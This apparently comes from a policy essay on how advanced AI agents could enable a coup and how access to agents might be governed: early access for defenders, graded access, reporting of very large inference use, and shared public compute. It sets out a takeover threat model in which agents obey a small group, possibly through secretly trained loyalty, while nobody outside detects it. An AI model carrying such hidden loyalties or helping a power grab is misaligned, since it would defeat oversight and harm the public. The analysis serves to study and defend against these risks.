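*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. People who seize power have always needed others to fight, administer and keep secrets, who can refuse. A leader with enough capable agents might no longer need them.

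The argument has four premises:

- Agents can do most of the work for which a seizure of power now needs people.
- One group has much better agents, or many more of them, than anyone who might resist.
- The agents obey that group, either openly or because someone has trained them to be secretly loyal.
- Nobody outside the group finds out in time to stop it.

The first premise is only partly true so far. By METR's measure of tokens per human working day, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would match 11,000 to 110,000 people if they all wrote continuously, but only on tasks the model can do. Anthropic considers a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, according to The Decoder, and warns that the same technology could support authoritarian surveillance. Commanding a police force or holding a capital city would take much more than office work.

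The second premise depends on how far ahead the leading developer is. Several companies now sell models of similar strength, and open-weight models follow within months, which makes a lasting monopoly unlikely. The argument would be much stronger if one developer's internal models moved a year or more ahead of everyone else's, or if a government merged the leading developers into a single project. It would be weaker if the agents reliably refused to help, or if an independent body could read the logs.

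Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share powerful abilities with several independent parties and check their models for hidden loyalties. They also want armed forces to buy AI from more than one supplier.

### The argument against wide access

Each additional customer may be the one who attacks. If a share q of customers would attempt a catastrophic attack, the chance that at least one of A randomly chosen customers would do so follows the same formula as repeated attempts at one target:

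1 − (1 − q)^A

Suppose q is one in 100,000. The chance would be 0.05 per cent among the roughly 50 organisations that had access to Mythos, and over 99.99 per cent among a million customers.

This argument assumes that one attacker can do enormous damage, that defenders with the same agents can't prevent it, that vetting won't find the attacker first, and that q isn't practically zero. The uneventful release of GPT-5.5 is only weak evidence that q is practically zero. A wave of successful attacks by small groups using rented agents would be strong evidence that it isn't, as would proof that organisations take longer to repair flaws than agents take to exploit them.

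The case for narrow access could be stronger in biology than in computer security, because a software company can release a patch in days, while a new vaccine takes months.

The two arguments are about deployments of different sizes. An attacker may need only a few dozen agents, whereas a group trying to take over a country would presumably need a great many. A government could therefore allow wide access to modest numbers of agents while closely watching the largest deployments, including those inside the developers. This would do little about abilities so dangerous that a single agent could cause serious harm.

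### Giving defenders access first

Developers can let defenders use a new model before the public gets it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The developer decides who counts as a defender. A small firm or independent researcher who isn't selected has to wait, and may be exposed to attack in the meantime if others obtain similar abilities.

The head start has to be longer than the time needed to find a flaw, repair it and install the repair. If these steps take five months and open-weight models are six months behind, defenders have a month to spare. With a lag of only four months, attackers have a month to exploit the flaw before defenders install the repair.

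GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox, which is good evidence that early access helps defenders find problems. The number of attacks this prevented is unknown, since attackers might never have found some of those flaws. Maintainers of free software, who often work unpaid, may also be unable to fix flaws as fast as agents report them.

### Grading access by purpose

Under graded access, customers get more access as they prove more about who they are and what they are doing. OpenAI's Daybreak already grades access to security abilities this way, but not the number of agents a customer can run. A provider could extend the approach to agent numbers by letting anyone run 100 agents and asking customers who want to run 10,000 for a purpose, a responsible person and a security plan.

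At present the provider decides who gets access. Large companies can give the vetting paperwork to their compliance staff, while a two-person firm or a university group has to do it instead of other work. Goemans and colleagues warn that requiring organisations to be licensed could favour established companies and become a box-ticking exercise.

Verifying a customer's purpose is most useful when the provider can compare that purpose with the customer's behaviour. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining signals, so that a provider might inspect selected records when a filter flags dangerous content and the customer's computing use suddenly rises. The provider could leave the activity alone if it fits a verified customer's purpose. They describe this idea as promising but don't report testing it. OpenAI would provide better evidence if it published how many Daybreak applicants it rejects and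 how many approved customers it later suspends.

### Reporting very large inference use

A government could require anyone who runs a very large number of agents to report it, whether they use a model provider, rented chips or their own chips. Of the proposals, only this one would directly cover a developer's internal agents. The legislature would set the threshold, and a regulator would receive the reports.

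The threshold would have to be far below the size of a leading developer's whole operation. A threshold of 160,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025, would not cover Anthropic's 30,000 agents even if they all had long contexts. A threshold of 5,000 would cover them even on the lowest estimate above. This is equivalent to about 28 Blackwell racks, enough to run 100,000 coding agents on Kimi K2.6. Renting those racks would cost roughly $145,000 to $240,000 a day, so hardly any small firm or research group would have to report.

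A useful report would give the peak number of agents, the tokens they produced, the model, the general purpose and the person responsible. A criminal wouldn't file one, so the regulator would need other records to compare the reports with. Cloud companies could supply records of their largest customers, but an organization that owns its chips could still hide how it uses them unless inspectors visited.

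Goemans and colleagues doubt that cloud companies could identify dangerous inference from its volume alone, because heavy use may become normal. They also list privacy law, contracts and coordination between providers as obstacles. Reporting only total usage would avoid most of the privacy problem, since it doesn't require any customer's text. But no government has yet shown that such reports would reveal a danger early enough to act on it.

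### Public and allied compute

Governments can also widen access by buying chips and sharing them. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries fund supercomputers, already does this. Researchers apply for time, and experts review the applications. Small firms can also apply and may pay nothing, but they have to write a proposal and wait for an answer.

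The undertaking's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, is Europe's largest public supercomputer and has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. If each chip performed like an H200 in the Artificial Analysis test, JUPITER could run about 34,000 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The true number would be lower because JUPITER's chips have less memory than H200s. JUPITER could therefore run about as many agents as Anthropic's main internal platform, but on a weaker model and only if the climate and physics researchers who use it gave up all their time on the machine.

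JUPITER shows that several governments can share a large machine and divide its time by merit, but they may still be unable to keep up with private developers, which add far more chips every year. Public chips also wouldn't give researchers access to the best closed models, so they would have to use open-weight models or persuade a developer to provide access.

Public ownership may reduce dependence on a few companies while giving more power to whoever controls the government. Shared control by several countries gives some protection against that, because no single leader could take over all the computing power by changing the rules, although the host country could still seize the building that houses it.
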